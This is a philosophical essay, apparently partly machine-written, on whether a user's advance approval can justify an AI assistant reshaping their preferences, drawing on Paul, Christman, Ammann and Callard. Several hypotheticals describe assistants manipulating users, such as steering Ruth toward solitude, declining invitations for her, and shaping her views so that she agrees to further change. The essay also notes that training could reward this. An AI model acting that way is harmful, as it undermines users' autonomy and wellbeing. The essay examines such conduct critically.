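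This is a reason to worry about systems that maximise the satisfaction of old preferences, but it is only indirect evidence against prior endorsement. The simulated assistants constantly pull people back towards their old preferences, whereas prior endorsement would also permit an assistant that exerted no pull. The assistants also never ask anyone to approve of a change, and a person who expected conditions to change might well approve of changing with them.

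The result also depends heavily on how the researchers defined utility. They measured it by how closely the values of people and their assistants fit current conditions, so anything that slows adaptation is bound to lower it once conditions change. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical prescriptions, and that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary. If the Russian nobleman's wife had kept her promise, he would have scored badly in their simulation because he would have lost his land while other landowners kept theirs, and his score would not have counted what the peasants gained by receiving it.

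## Transformative experiences: changes that cannot be judged in advance

The Russian nobleman knew what he was afraid of becoming, because he had grown up among landowners. Other people have to approve or refuse a change without knowing what life will be like after it. The philosopher L. A. Paul, who has written about nudges with Sunstein, wrote about such changes in her 2014 book, *Transformative Experience*.

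Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person both epistemically and personally. An epistemic transformation teaches a person something that she could not have learned without the experience. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on the idea, repeats Paul's example of the durian, a pungent fruit. Nobody who hasn't eaten one can tell from other people's descriptions what it tastes like or whether they will enjoy it. A personal transformation changes a person's core preferences, which eating a durian rarely does.

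Paul's most extreme example is becoming a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love it and would never go back, but they can't explain to humans what it is like. Her main example is having a first child.

### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a couple who decide whether to have a child in the way that guides for prospective parents advise, by reflecting carefully on what it would be like for them. She argues that they cannot choose rationally in this way. The argument has four premises:

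1. To choose rationally, people need at least a rough value for each possible outcome.
2. For a couple who decide in this way, the value of having a child depends largely on what it is like to live through.
3. They cannot know what it is like until they have a child.
4. Having a child may also change the preferences by which they judge it.

Paul supports the premise about ignorance with a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows everything about light and the human eye but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether red would delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position, because no other experience closely resembles having a child of one's own.

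Decision theorists have rules for choosing under ignorance. A cautious person, for example, can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that these rules still need a value for each outcome. Someone who has never tried Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, can list the outcomes as "delicious" and "disgusting", but doesn't know how delicious or disgusting it would be. Paul would attribute a correct guess to luck.

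Couples who decide against having children because they imagine they would hate it don't know what parenthood would be like for them either, so the argument applies equally to them.

### Approval of something else

Paul's premise that people can't know in advance what a transformative experience will be like is a problem for prior endorsement. People approve of a change under some description, and what happens to them may not fit it. Paul could be right about rational choice without damaging the test, because if Ruth has authority over her own life, her agreement can count even when she reasons badly.

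Suppose Hana is considering an AI companion, a chatbot designed for a personal relationship. She pictures something like a pen friend, and she approves. Three years later, the companion is the centre of her life, and she feels an attachment unlike any she has known. Nobody has shown that AI companions transform people in Paul's sense, but falling in love is a standard example of such a transformation, so it seems possible. If it happens, the relationship Hana ends up with is not the pen friendship she approved of.

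Ruth also agreed to "quieter evenings" without knowing that two friendships would lapse, but her assistant could have warned her. If Paul is right, Hana couldn't have known from any warning what the attachment would be like.

One can taste a little durian and then decide, but this remedy fails for Hana. By the time she knows what the relationship is like, it may have changed what she wants, so her verdict will be a later endorsement. It is also hard to ask whether she would have approved had she known what it was like, because the experience that would teach her this could also change the preferences she would have judged it by.

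Paul goes further in a reply to the philosopher John Collins, saying that on one theory of preferences, people who cannot grasp an outcome have no real preferences about it (quoted in Villiger's 2024 review of the debate, *Transformative Experience*). Hana's approval would then be worse than ill-informed, because there would be no fact about whether she preferred her new life to her old one. This seems too strong as a general rule, because people who have never had a leg amputated without anaesthetic can still prefer to avoid it. Villiger accepts that such cases are exceptions.

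Refusing also seems to require less knowledge than approving. Hana can turn down a companion without knowing what she is missing, just as she can turn down a stranger's invitation, because the decision is hers. Her ignorance makes the refusal poor evidence of what would be good for her, but it doesn't entitle anyone to change her anyway.

### Putting odds on the later self

Pettigrew suggests that people treat uncertainty about their future preferences like other kinds of uncertainty and use evidence about how the experience has changed others. In a deliberately simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, if 95% of new parents wished they were childless again, someone considering parenthood would have a 95% chance of coming to wish the same.

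In Hana's case, suppose that 70% of people like her come to value life with a companion at 8, and the other 30% at −6. Her life without one is worth 2. If she goes entirely by what her later self will value, to leave aside the question of how to weight the two selves, the companion is worth

> 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−6) = 3.8

and she has a reason to approve. If she understands both outcomes and accepts the odds, her approval covers the gamble, and she can't complain that she never agreed to the risk of losing.

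But the calculation uses values that Paul thinks Hana cannot know. If the bad outcome is really worth −14, the companion is worth only 1.4 and she should refuse. The odds may also be wrong for her. The encyclopedia describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss, who supposes that half of all people who give birth find it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural find it so. Someone who might decline one therefore doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Hana may similarly belong to a group with different odds, without knowing what distinguishes it.

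Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. Looking seems reasonable, which makes the example a convincing reply to Paul's claim that people cannot make such estimates.

However, looking into the box doesn't change what people care about. Paul's vampires are just as unanimous in recommending their new life, but many people would still hesitate to join them, because becoming a vampire may be what makes vampires recommend it. People who have used AI companions aren't even unanimous, since some participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

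### Learning from other people

Elizabeth Harman thinks that people can learn something about parenthood by helping to raise a much younger sibling, or by watching a close friend become a parent. Paul replied that if these experiences taught Harman enough, becoming a parent was not transformative for her, because she had already been through the relevant change. *Transformative experiences* (2015), an online discussion with Paul and the psychologist Paul Bloom, includes the firmer reply that having nieces or babysitting does not help, because the transformation comes from attachment to a particular child.

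Harman's point is still useful for prior endorsement because it shows that the same change can be unforeseeable for one person and fairly predictable for another. If Hana has watched her brother change over years with a companion, she knows much more about what she is approving.

By Harman's argument about attachment, though, his gladness is weak evidence that Hana should follow him. Villiger cites a finding about illness that raises the same difficulty. People with serious conditions, from paraplegia to cancer, consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people imagine theirs would be with the same conditions. The healthy people may be mistaken about what illness is like, or illness may have changed what the patients value. Reports of wellbeing alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the healthy people have made a mistake by their own standards only if the first is true.

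Villiger also reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, who found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is evidence against the view that feelings about transformative experiences are uniquely hard to predict. But people are not good at predicting their feelings about familiar outcomes either, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

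### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. A couple can't know whether they will enjoy being parents, but they can know whether they want to find out what it is like and who they will become. If they do, they can choose rationally on that basis, however the experience turns out.

Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. One objection is that if the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other consideration, it should also be able to outweigh the value of discovery. Curiosity is also little help in choosing between two transformative options, such as emigrating or having a child, because either would satisfy it. The encyclopedia adds that wanting to find out what parenthood is like shows little concern for the child.

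This proposal has an advantage for prior endorsement, because someone who wants to discover who she will become has approved of something that really happens. A person who eats durian out of curiosity has no complaint if it tastes awful. But this kind of approval covers almost any outcome, so a developer could cite it to defend almost any result. It is also rare. Hana wants company in the evenings, and most people who open a chatbot want help with something like an email. It would be dishonest to say they volunteered to find out who they might become.

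### When the feeling matters less

Other critics deny that the value of these choices depends so much on what they are like to live through. Bykvist and Stefánsson apply the term "texture fetishist" to anyone for whom the experience largely determines an outcome's value. Antti Kauppinen argues that people should base major choices on whether an option is objectively valuable, builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of a trans person whose life before transition is so bad that transition is a rational choice, even if they can't know exactly what it will be like.

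Paul accepts that other considerations can matter, but replies that an experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs them. Villiger has defended her on this point. This possibility makes it hard to calculate the best option, but it matters less for approval. Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy. His approval didn't rest on a prediction about how the life would feel, so his later misery doesn't show that he approved of something else.

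This is the most helpful of the replies for prior endorsement, and it suggests that a developer could ask users why they want a companion. If Hana wants one because she expects to enjoy it, her approval depends on something she may be unable to foresee. But if she wants to practise conversation so that she can make friends, anyone can check whether the companion is helping her do that. Her approval would then not cover a companion that became a substitute for friends, however much she enjoyed it.

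### Opting, converting and drifting

All these replies imagine someone who knows that she faces a momentous choice. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had already asked what happens when she doesn't. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) uses its title word for decisions that are likely to transform a person's beliefs and values and that she can't reverse, except perhaps with prohibitive difficulty. She must also believe that she has a genuine choice and that it is transformative and irrevocable. Afterwards, she keeps judging the life she chose against the one she rejected. A possible example is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne to marry the woman he loved.

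In converting, a person knows that her life is about to change but does not believe that she has a choice. Converts typically feel compelled and come to see their former lives as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was converting when he went to live as a peasant. In drifting, people believe that they have a choice but do not realise that what they choose will transform them.

People could undergo any of these through AI. Hana would be opting if she decided one day to make an AI companion her partner for life. A man might be converting if his chatbot had convinced him that he must abandon his career to serve a cause. But drifting best describes gradual change through daily use. Ruth accepted a suggestion for a quiet evening, and later another, without ever deciding to become a solitary person.

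Ullmann-Margalit's account of opting requires a sharp break, and she sets aside the small changes that accumulate as people grow older. Later philosophers do consider these changes. Villiger's review describes Carel and Kidd's idea of a cumulative transformative experience, in which no single step transforms the person but all of them together do. Love is often an example. Having coffee with a new acquaintance changes very little, but couples looking back after decades together may find that they could not have imagined the result when they met.

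Drifting is a serious problem for prior endorsement because the person never considers the change. She does consent to each step, but she is only agreeing to a novel or an evening at home. Drifting also weakens later endorsement. Someone who opted can compare her life with the one she remembers turning down, but Ruth in December can't make that comparison because she never turned anything down.

Small steps can also help. Ullmann-Margalit later suggested that people approach big decisions reasonably by making them less abrupt and easier to undo, for example by living together before they marry. Hana could try a companion for a month. But couples who move in together usually know what they are testing and can still move out. A trial month protects Hana only if she knows what to look for and reviews the trial before her preferences have changed much. Otherwise small steps may lead her to a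 change she would have refused at the outset, as they did the less flexible Ruth.

A developer with records of many users may be able to see how gradual changes add up, even when no individual user can. If it told people what daily use tends to do over a year, some who would have drifted into a change could opt for or against it instead. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that others have a moral duty not to interfere when people choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. If he is right, a developer that knows about a transformation and doesn't tell its users denies them that choice.

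### Predictions from similar people

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) asks whether an AI system could supply the knowledge that people lack in transformative choices. Even assuming that the system draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, he concludes that it could not make these choices rational.

The data needed to compare different people's utilities may not exist. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires two points known on both scales, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and no such points seem to exist for two people's utilities. An AI system could instead use ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", but people may mean different things by these words, and liking is only part of value. It also couldn't infer the best option from what people choose, as a streaming service does with films, because people who face a transformative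 choice don't know which option is best for them.

Villiger argues that personal data would not solve this. Some bioethicists have proposed a system that predicts what an incapacitated patient would want from sources such as emails and social media posts. Suppose a similar system predicts whether a woman would value parenthood, and she watches many videos of babies. To infer anything from the videos, the system needs a generalisation learned from other people, such as that those who watch more of them value parenthood more. So the prediction rests either on what other people valued about parenthood or on what the woman valued about other things.

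Villiger also considers a "digital twin", a chatbot trained to imitate the woman as she would be after having a child. Even if developers could build an accurate one, it would only imitate a parent, and he sees no reason to think it would help her more than talking to a real parent who was once like her. No prediction can settle how much weight she should give her later preferences, because that is an ethical question.

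The objection to learning from similar people seems too strict. A patient whose doctor says that 90 of 100 similar patients recovered would be foolish to ignore the figure just because it came from other people. According to *Transformative Decision* (2018), Paul's main complaint about data on large groups is that they lack detail about how a particular person will respond. More data on closely similar people could reduce that problem. Paul also accepts that very accurate science can sometimes replace imagination. People can rationally refuse heroin without trying it, because researchers know what it does to those who take it.

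The greater difficulty for prior endorsement is what such a system would predict. It could predict whether Hana will be glad of her companion in three years, but that would be later endorsement. It could instead predict whether she would approve beforehand, from the answers of people like her who were asked before they started. But those people knew no more than she does about what they were approving, and asking more of them would not supply that knowledge.

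Predictions based on similar people can still help if the developer shares them with Hana and lets her decide. She might learn that most people like her see their friends less after two years and no longer mind. She still won't know what that life is like, but she can approve or refuse it based on a much better description than "a pen friend".

### How much a person can foresee

The test is clearest for foreseeable changes, where the person has already experienced enough of what she is approving to judge it. The man who wants to like mushrooms knows what enjoying a vegetable is like. Ruth in January has spent quiet evenings at home, so she knows roughly what enjoying them more would mean. Their approval covers the change, provided nothing else comes with it.

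People can correctly predict some changes in themselves without knowing what those changes will be like from the inside. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends had. He had a child and became just as boring, as he had predicted, but he was happy. Ruth can't know what a settled preference for solitude would be like either, because she has never lived that way. People can still approve of such a change within limits they can describe, such as enjoying solitude but seeing friends every week. If the change goes beyond those limits, the earlier approval no longer covers it, and the developer has to ask again.

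When a shift is unforeseeable, nobody can tell the person even what kind of change to expect. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which makes some people kinder and some more callous, and hardly changes others. A recruit can approve of going to war without approving of becoming callous. The first people to spend ten years with a new kind of AI companion are in a similar position, although their experience may show later users what kind of change to expect. Since the first users can't endorse the result in advance, they can only decide whether to accept the way the companion will influence them.

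## Approving a process of influence instead of its result

A first-year student starting a philosophy course can't say what she will care about by the end, but she already knows a good deal about which kinds of influence she would accept from her teachers. She expects them to set difficult books, challenge her beliefs and mark her essays honestly. She would object if they flattered her into agreeing with them or threatened to fail her for disagreeing.

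By enrolling, she gives a process endorsement, meaning she approves a way of being influenced without knowing what preferences will result. Hana can do the same with her AI companion. She has never felt the attachment it may produce, but she knows from ordinary life how it feels when someone teases her, hurries her or makes her feel guilty for leaving, so she can judge these methods by standards she already has.

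It is less obvious why approving of a method should count in favour of its results. One reason comes from philosophers who hold that a preference is a person's own because of how she came to have it.

### Resisting a change

Christman (1991) defends a view of this kind in *Autonomy and Personal History*. Some rival views make autonomy depend only on whether a person's desires form a coherent whole. Christman replies that a manipulator could condition someone so thoroughly, even over her entire life, that all her desires fit together. Only the history of her desires would then show that anything was wrong.

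Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions of Christman's account. In simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she did not resist the desire as it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to how it was developing;
2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

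Christman requires only minimal rationality. A person's beliefs must not obviously contradict each other, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C.

Ruth's taste for solitude is not autonomous if she would have resisted the novels, the suggestions and the excuses had she noticed them and seen where they were leading. This is true however happy she is with it in December.

Someone who wouldn't resist a change hasn't necessarily approved it in advance. The person whose recommender made her fonder of oat milk never approved of the change, but she probably wouldn't have resisted it either, so the new taste can count as her own on Christman's account. A person can also endorse a process in advance but resist the desire as it develops, like a man who enrols at a fitness camp to learn to love running, fights the instructors all week, and goes home loving it.

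Hana's answer on the first day also has the advantage of coming before the companion could influence her. Someone who resists a change usually does so while it is under way, when it may already have made her less inclined to resist. A pleasant companion could have this effect on Hana without stopping her from reflecting, so Christman's second condition wouldn't rule it out.

Christman later replaced resistance with alienation. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) sets out the revised account from Christman's book *The Politics of Persons*. The test is how a person would react if she reflected critically on one of her basic values, in a variety of conditions and with an adequate account of how she acquired it. She is alienated from the value if she feels that it constrains her and wants to repudiate it. Requiring the same reaction in varied conditions helps answer the objection that Ruth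 might say yes after a dull party and no before a good one.

Quante objects that the revised account excludes too little, because on the most charitable reading only deep alienation counts against a preference. If Hana felt uneasy on learning how her companion had won her over, her attachment would still pass the test. A developer who wants her approval should look for more than the absence of deep alienation.

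### Three people who come to love jazz

The AI researcher Nora Ammann applies a procedural standard directly to AI systems. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that people's values can change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of political institutions, so calling a change legitimate doesn't mean that the new values are good. Legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it.

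Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep from boredom at a jazz concert but suspects that the friend who took him hears something in the music that he doesn't. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them a lot of videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, and goes to concerts and reads books about it.

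Daniel could have given up at any point, so Ammann considers his change legitimate. Elsa may have gone freely to the first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to steer what happened to her. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Finley was not coerced but never set out to appreciate jazz, and the system served its owner's commercial interests. Such systems can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect and change course.

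The table applies Christman's question, Ammann's question and the prior endorsement test to each of them.

| | Would they have resisted? | Could they change course? | Did they approve of the process beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | No | Yes | Yes, because he chose it himself |
| Elsa | Perhaps not, but the cult hindered her reflection | Hardly | At most, they approved of the first meetings |
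| Finley | It depends on how Finley feels about recommender systems | Partly | No |

Finley could have closed the app on any evening. But people watching one more video about Thelonious Monk don't think of it as a step towards new values, and being able to stop doesn't help them much if they don't know their values are changing.

*Who's in Charge?* applies procedural standards to real conversations, using rules to decide whether a chatbot has distorted a user's value judgments. The rules exclude cases where the user keeps a critical distance and reaches their own conclusions, where the chatbot helps them put into words values they already held, or where correcting a factual mistake leads naturally to a change of values. A transcript can contain evidence of all these things, but it will seldom show whether the user approved of the process before it began.

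### Pursuing a value before understanding it

Daniel's suspicion that jazz has something to offer is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason. Callard introduces the idea in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) to explain how someone can rationally pursue a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. Such a person knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

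Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this pursuit aspiration and contrasts it with self-cultivation, drawing her main examples from her own life. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the meat they had cooked, and came to think that a good guest would eat it with pleasure. She set about changing her tastes, which was self-cultivation because she already valued hospitality and could see what she would gain. Her effort to become a classicist in her early twenties was aspiration. She could have said only vaguely that she wanted a fulfilling life, and she struggled through thousands of pages of translation partly to find out what was good about doing so.

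The man who wants to like mushrooms is a self-cultivator, so he can endorse the result. An aspirant can't endorse the result in any detail, but she can endorse the process of influence.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but also wants to appreciate music, although she can't explain what she expects to get out of it. Callard thinks Jane acts on a single reason with two "faces": the grade, which appeals to her as she is now, and the value of music, which reflects the person she is trying to become.

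Jane would reject any method that earned her the grade without helping her appreciate music. She would turn down an AI tutor's list of clever remarks to memorise about each symphony, which Brad would accept. Process endorsement depends on people being able to rule out methods, as Jane can, even when they can't describe the result.

Katsafanas doubts that Jane needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but he kept doing it because he liked being outside and clearing his mind, and he came to love running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run throughout, though their balance changed. He adds that people only partly understand most of their goals, and that Jane can point to people she respects who value music. On either view, Jane has a good reason to enrol, so process endorsement doesn't depend on who is right.

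But Katsafanas also notices that Callard's aspirants all have models to learn from. The first people to spend ten years with an AI companion have no such models, so they have weaker grounds for thinking that the process leads to anything worth having.

Callard uses aspiration to explain what university students are doing. She thinks it would be disrespectful to treat them like young children, for whom adults decide what is worth valuing. She also thinks it would be a mistake to treat them as consumers, because a good consumer already knows what she wants, and students come partly to find that out. They need their teachers' help, but learning what is good for them is their own work. Callard's best teacher listened intently and then often said only, "Another sentence." An AI tutor that supplied the next sentence would take over the part of the work that makes the change the student's own.

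Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, but a developer can't assume this. Elsa might have joined the cult with the same kind of inkling that Daniel had about jazz, and people also have inklings about things that turn out to be worthless.

### What Hana would have to agree to

These accounts suggest what a usable process endorsement should specify. The table lists some terms Hana might accept before she starts using her companion.

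| Term | What Hana might accept |
|---|---|
| Methods | The companion may joke, disagree and suggest topics, but may not claim to be lonely or plead with her to stay |
| Purpose | Practising conversation so that she can make friends |
| Pace | Half an hour a day at most for the first three months |
| Review dates | After one month, three months and a year, with her original answers in front of her |
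| Way out | She can stop whenever she likes, and the company won't send messages urging her to return |
| Who may invoke it | Hana, and the company that asked her, for this version of the companion only |

The permitted methods have to cover the design of the product as well as the companion's words. Kanwal and Tran separate an AI system's actions from its "interaction structure", meaning how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control this structure. A company could keep every promise about what the companion says and still change Hana with a counter that shows how many days in a row she has visited.

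The stated purpose lets Hana object to methods that nobody thought to list, just as Jane could object to the clever remarks. The limit on pace gives Hana time to notice a change while she can still judge it by her original standards.

Review dates are necessary because approving of how a preference begins doesn't settle whether to keep it. *Beyond History* takes up Mele's argument that full autonomy also depends on how a person continues to hold an attitude and how it influences her behaviour. Each review should compare Hana with how she was at the start, because steps that she approves one at a time can add up to a large change.

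Being able to leave gives Hana the power that Ammann considers important, but leaving only stops the influence. If she has lost the habit of ringing her friends, closing her account won't bring it back. The company should therefore tell her beforehand which changes are hard to reverse.

The last term stops anyone else from using her approval. A company that buys the companion and retrains it to sell holidays has to ask her again.

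*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that requirements such as reflective endorsement, disclosure, reversibility and the ability to contest a system's influence should become stronger as the system gains power over people's preferences. On this principle, one sentence might be enough for a recipe app, since few people would want to negotiate six terms with it, but a companion that Hana talks to every night would need all six.

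### Approval that excludes nothing

Suppose the company instead asks Hana to agree to any influence that improves her experience. If she signs, almost nothing the companion does could break the agreement. She would have agreed to a companion that encouraged her to go out and also to one that kept her at home. Callard objects similarly to Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of discovery, calling that reason "promiscuous".

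Broad approval can still be meaningful, though. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. A novice entering a monastery promises obedience without knowing everything the abbot may ask, but he knows the monastery's rule and has met monks who have lived by it for decades. Hana knows far less about what the company might do. If she can't name anything her approval rules out, it gives the company very little justification.

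### A process that must not stop halfway

Ammann's standard gives weight to the power to stop, but stopping is sometimes harmful. Suppose an AI system treats a man's fear of dogs in sessions that help only if he stays until the fear fades, and make it worse if he leaves early. If he quits whenever he feels frightened, he defeats the purpose of the treatment.

He can approve of this feature of the treatment too, if he knows about it beforehand. If each session lasts forty minutes and he is free to quit between sessions, he still controls the treatment as a whole. Even during a session, the system should remind him of what he agreed to and let him leave. It is harder to justify longer commitments, such as the directives in which some psychiatric patients ask doctors to override their later refusals.

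### A good result without approval

Jazz may be the best thing that has happened to Finley in years, even though Finley never gave any approval. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically turned everyone in the world against war, unless people could back out. She thinks abandoning the standard would risk much worse.

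Insisting on approval has fewer drawbacks for a single user, because one can judge the company's conduct separately from the result. Finley has every reason to keep going to concerts, but can still complain that the company never asked them when it could easily have done so. This complaint makes less sense when nobody was running a process, as when a man loses his racist preferences by getting to know a new neighbour. It is therefore reasonable to demand process endorsement of a company that deliberately influences its users, but not of every influence in a person's life.

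### An approved process with an appalling result

In a hypothetical example, Tom asks an AI system to test his political opinions for an hour a week. It must use only accurate information and give him the best arguments on every side, and he can quit whenever he likes. The system keeps to these terms. A year later, Tom believes that people who don't follow politics should lose the right to vote, and he has stopped speaking to his sister because she is one of them.

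A preference can be Tom's own and still be a bad thing for a company to have caused, so it isn't enough to reply that his new preferences are his own, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Christman's account does support the claim that they are his own, since it doesn't disqualify a preference because of its content. But Tom's approval only removes his own complaint that the company interfered with him. It doesn't remove any complaint his sister has, because she didn't approve of anything.

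Another reply is that the process must have been unfair, or it wouldn't have ended so badly. Sometimes this is true, and an investigation would find that the system had presented facts selectively. But someone who says this about every bad result is judging the result, and their approval of the process no longer affects their verdict.

A more promising reply is to ask whether the change is an improvement by the person's own standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) discusses theories on which a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, or explains how to reconcile two conflicting values. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which tells her when each matters more. Asking this question at Tom's review dates would help, but he can probably claim that his change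 also corrected an omission, because he had overlooked how much damage ignorant voters do.

The most practical reply is to approve the process only within limits on its results. Kanwal and Tran treat meta-preferences similarly, as constraints on how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs while trying to improve their life. Tom could have asked the system to stop and consult him if he fell out with his family, slept badly or began to despise people he used to like. He could have set these limits without foreseeing his new opinions, because he already understood what it would mean to lose his sister.

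Limits work less well when they concern what the person has set out to examine. Suppose a student from a religious family enrols on the philosophy course on condition that she doesn't lose her faith. If her teachers must steer her away from every argument that might shake it, she is no longer taking the course she wanted. It would be better to treat the limit as a signal to pause and ask her whether to continue. But by then she will have taken part of the course, which may have influenced her answer.

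## When the person who approves has already been influenced

Before her course began, the philosophy student could at least say what she wanted. People who use an AI assistant every day may have no such moment, because the assistant was already influencing them when it asked for their approval.

Suppose Ruth had used her assistant for three years before it offered, in January, to help her enjoy solitude. Whenever she mentioned a party, it remarked that parties sounded draining, and it often spoke warmly of people who are happy alone. By January she envies such people, so she says yes. Her envy would be a good reason to accept her answer if it had come from somewhere else, but the assistant produced it and then relied on it to get her approval.

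This is the two-step route that Ashton and Franklin worried about, in which a system changes someone's meta-preferences and then, with her permission, her other preferences. Requiring approval could even encourage it. If an assistant may change preferences only in users who agree, and it scores better after changing them, training will favour whatever makes more users agree, even if nobody at the company plans this.

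### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two philosophers at the same university. Ann works extremely hard because she has long valued philosophy above everything else. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too, and works shorter hours. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values and remove any that compete with them. When Beth reflects on her new devotion to work, she is entirely happy with it.

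If the dean now offers to help Beth work even longer hours, she will approve. She has no doubts, and the offer fits everything she thinks worthwhile, so her approval passes both checks from the debate between Frankfurt and Watson. The philosopher Cyr explains that brainwashing cases like hers are a popular objection to theories like Frankfurt's. Mele, like Christman, thinks a person's history also matters. He holds that Ann is autonomous with respect to her values but Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise hers.

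Frankfurt accepted that people can be responsible for acting on desires they identify with, however those desires arose. He may be right about Beth's responsibility for what she does next. But the dean still can't justify what he did by pointing to her approval, because he produced that approval himself.

Ruth's case is less extreme. She heard every remark about parties and could have disagreed, so the assistant didn't bypass her judgment completely. Her approval should still count for something, though less than it would have three years earlier.

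### The fox and the grapes

Approval can also reflect a lack of options. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what is possible for them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. Elster objects that the fox thinks them sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Strictly speaking, this fox has changed a belief, but he could also have stopped wanting the grapes while knowing they were ripe.

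In an invented example, Omar's friends have moved away and the last bus leaves his town at six. He says he never cared much for company, and he approves when an AI assistant offers to make him more content on his own. Nobody has manipulated him, but he might answer differently if the buses ran until midnight. To find out, a developer could ask him to imagine that they did.

Some adaptive preferences are not suspect. A runner with a ruined knee may come to love swimming and be glad of it for the rest of her life, even if a surgeon later repairs the knee. An AI system that controls a person's options is more worrying. If Ruth's assistant turns down invitations for her until they stop coming, she may decide that parties were never much fun. The assistant would then have obtained her approval without ever discussing parties with her.

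### Gandhi's pills

Even if someone's first approval is entirely her own, her later ones may not be. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines that someone offers Gandhi, a pacifist, $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses. But he accepts the same amount to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity.

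Suppose Gandhi is willing to take five of these pills but no more. After the fifth, he has 95% of his original reluctance, and this slightly altered Gandhi, who doesn't mind dropping to 90%, decides whether to take a sixth. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with losing another five points, he will have no reluctance left after twenty rounds and $100 million. The original Gandhi would have been appalled by this result, even though each version approved of the next five pills.

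The less flexible Ruth drifted into solitude in two steps because she didn't foresee the second. Gandhi's problem is worse because he could foresee all hundred pills and still be unable to rely on himself to stop. If he refuses the first pill, he gives up $1 million to avoid a change hardly anyone would notice. Alexander suggests that he swear to stop at five, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit of five is arbitrary, but it works if Gandhi treats it as binding.

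The pill example also shows a weakness in regular reviews. Alexander imagines that the 95% Gandhi already thinks of the original as a "stuck-up goody-goody". Similarly, a company can show Hana her original answers whenever it asks whether to continue with her companion, but she will judge them by her present standards.

### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how often chatbots take over people's judgment, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One model removed those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient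 measure on a scale with only four levels.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since conversations seldom reveal someone's values, they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as expressions of regret. The table combines their results with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

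| Distortion of | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

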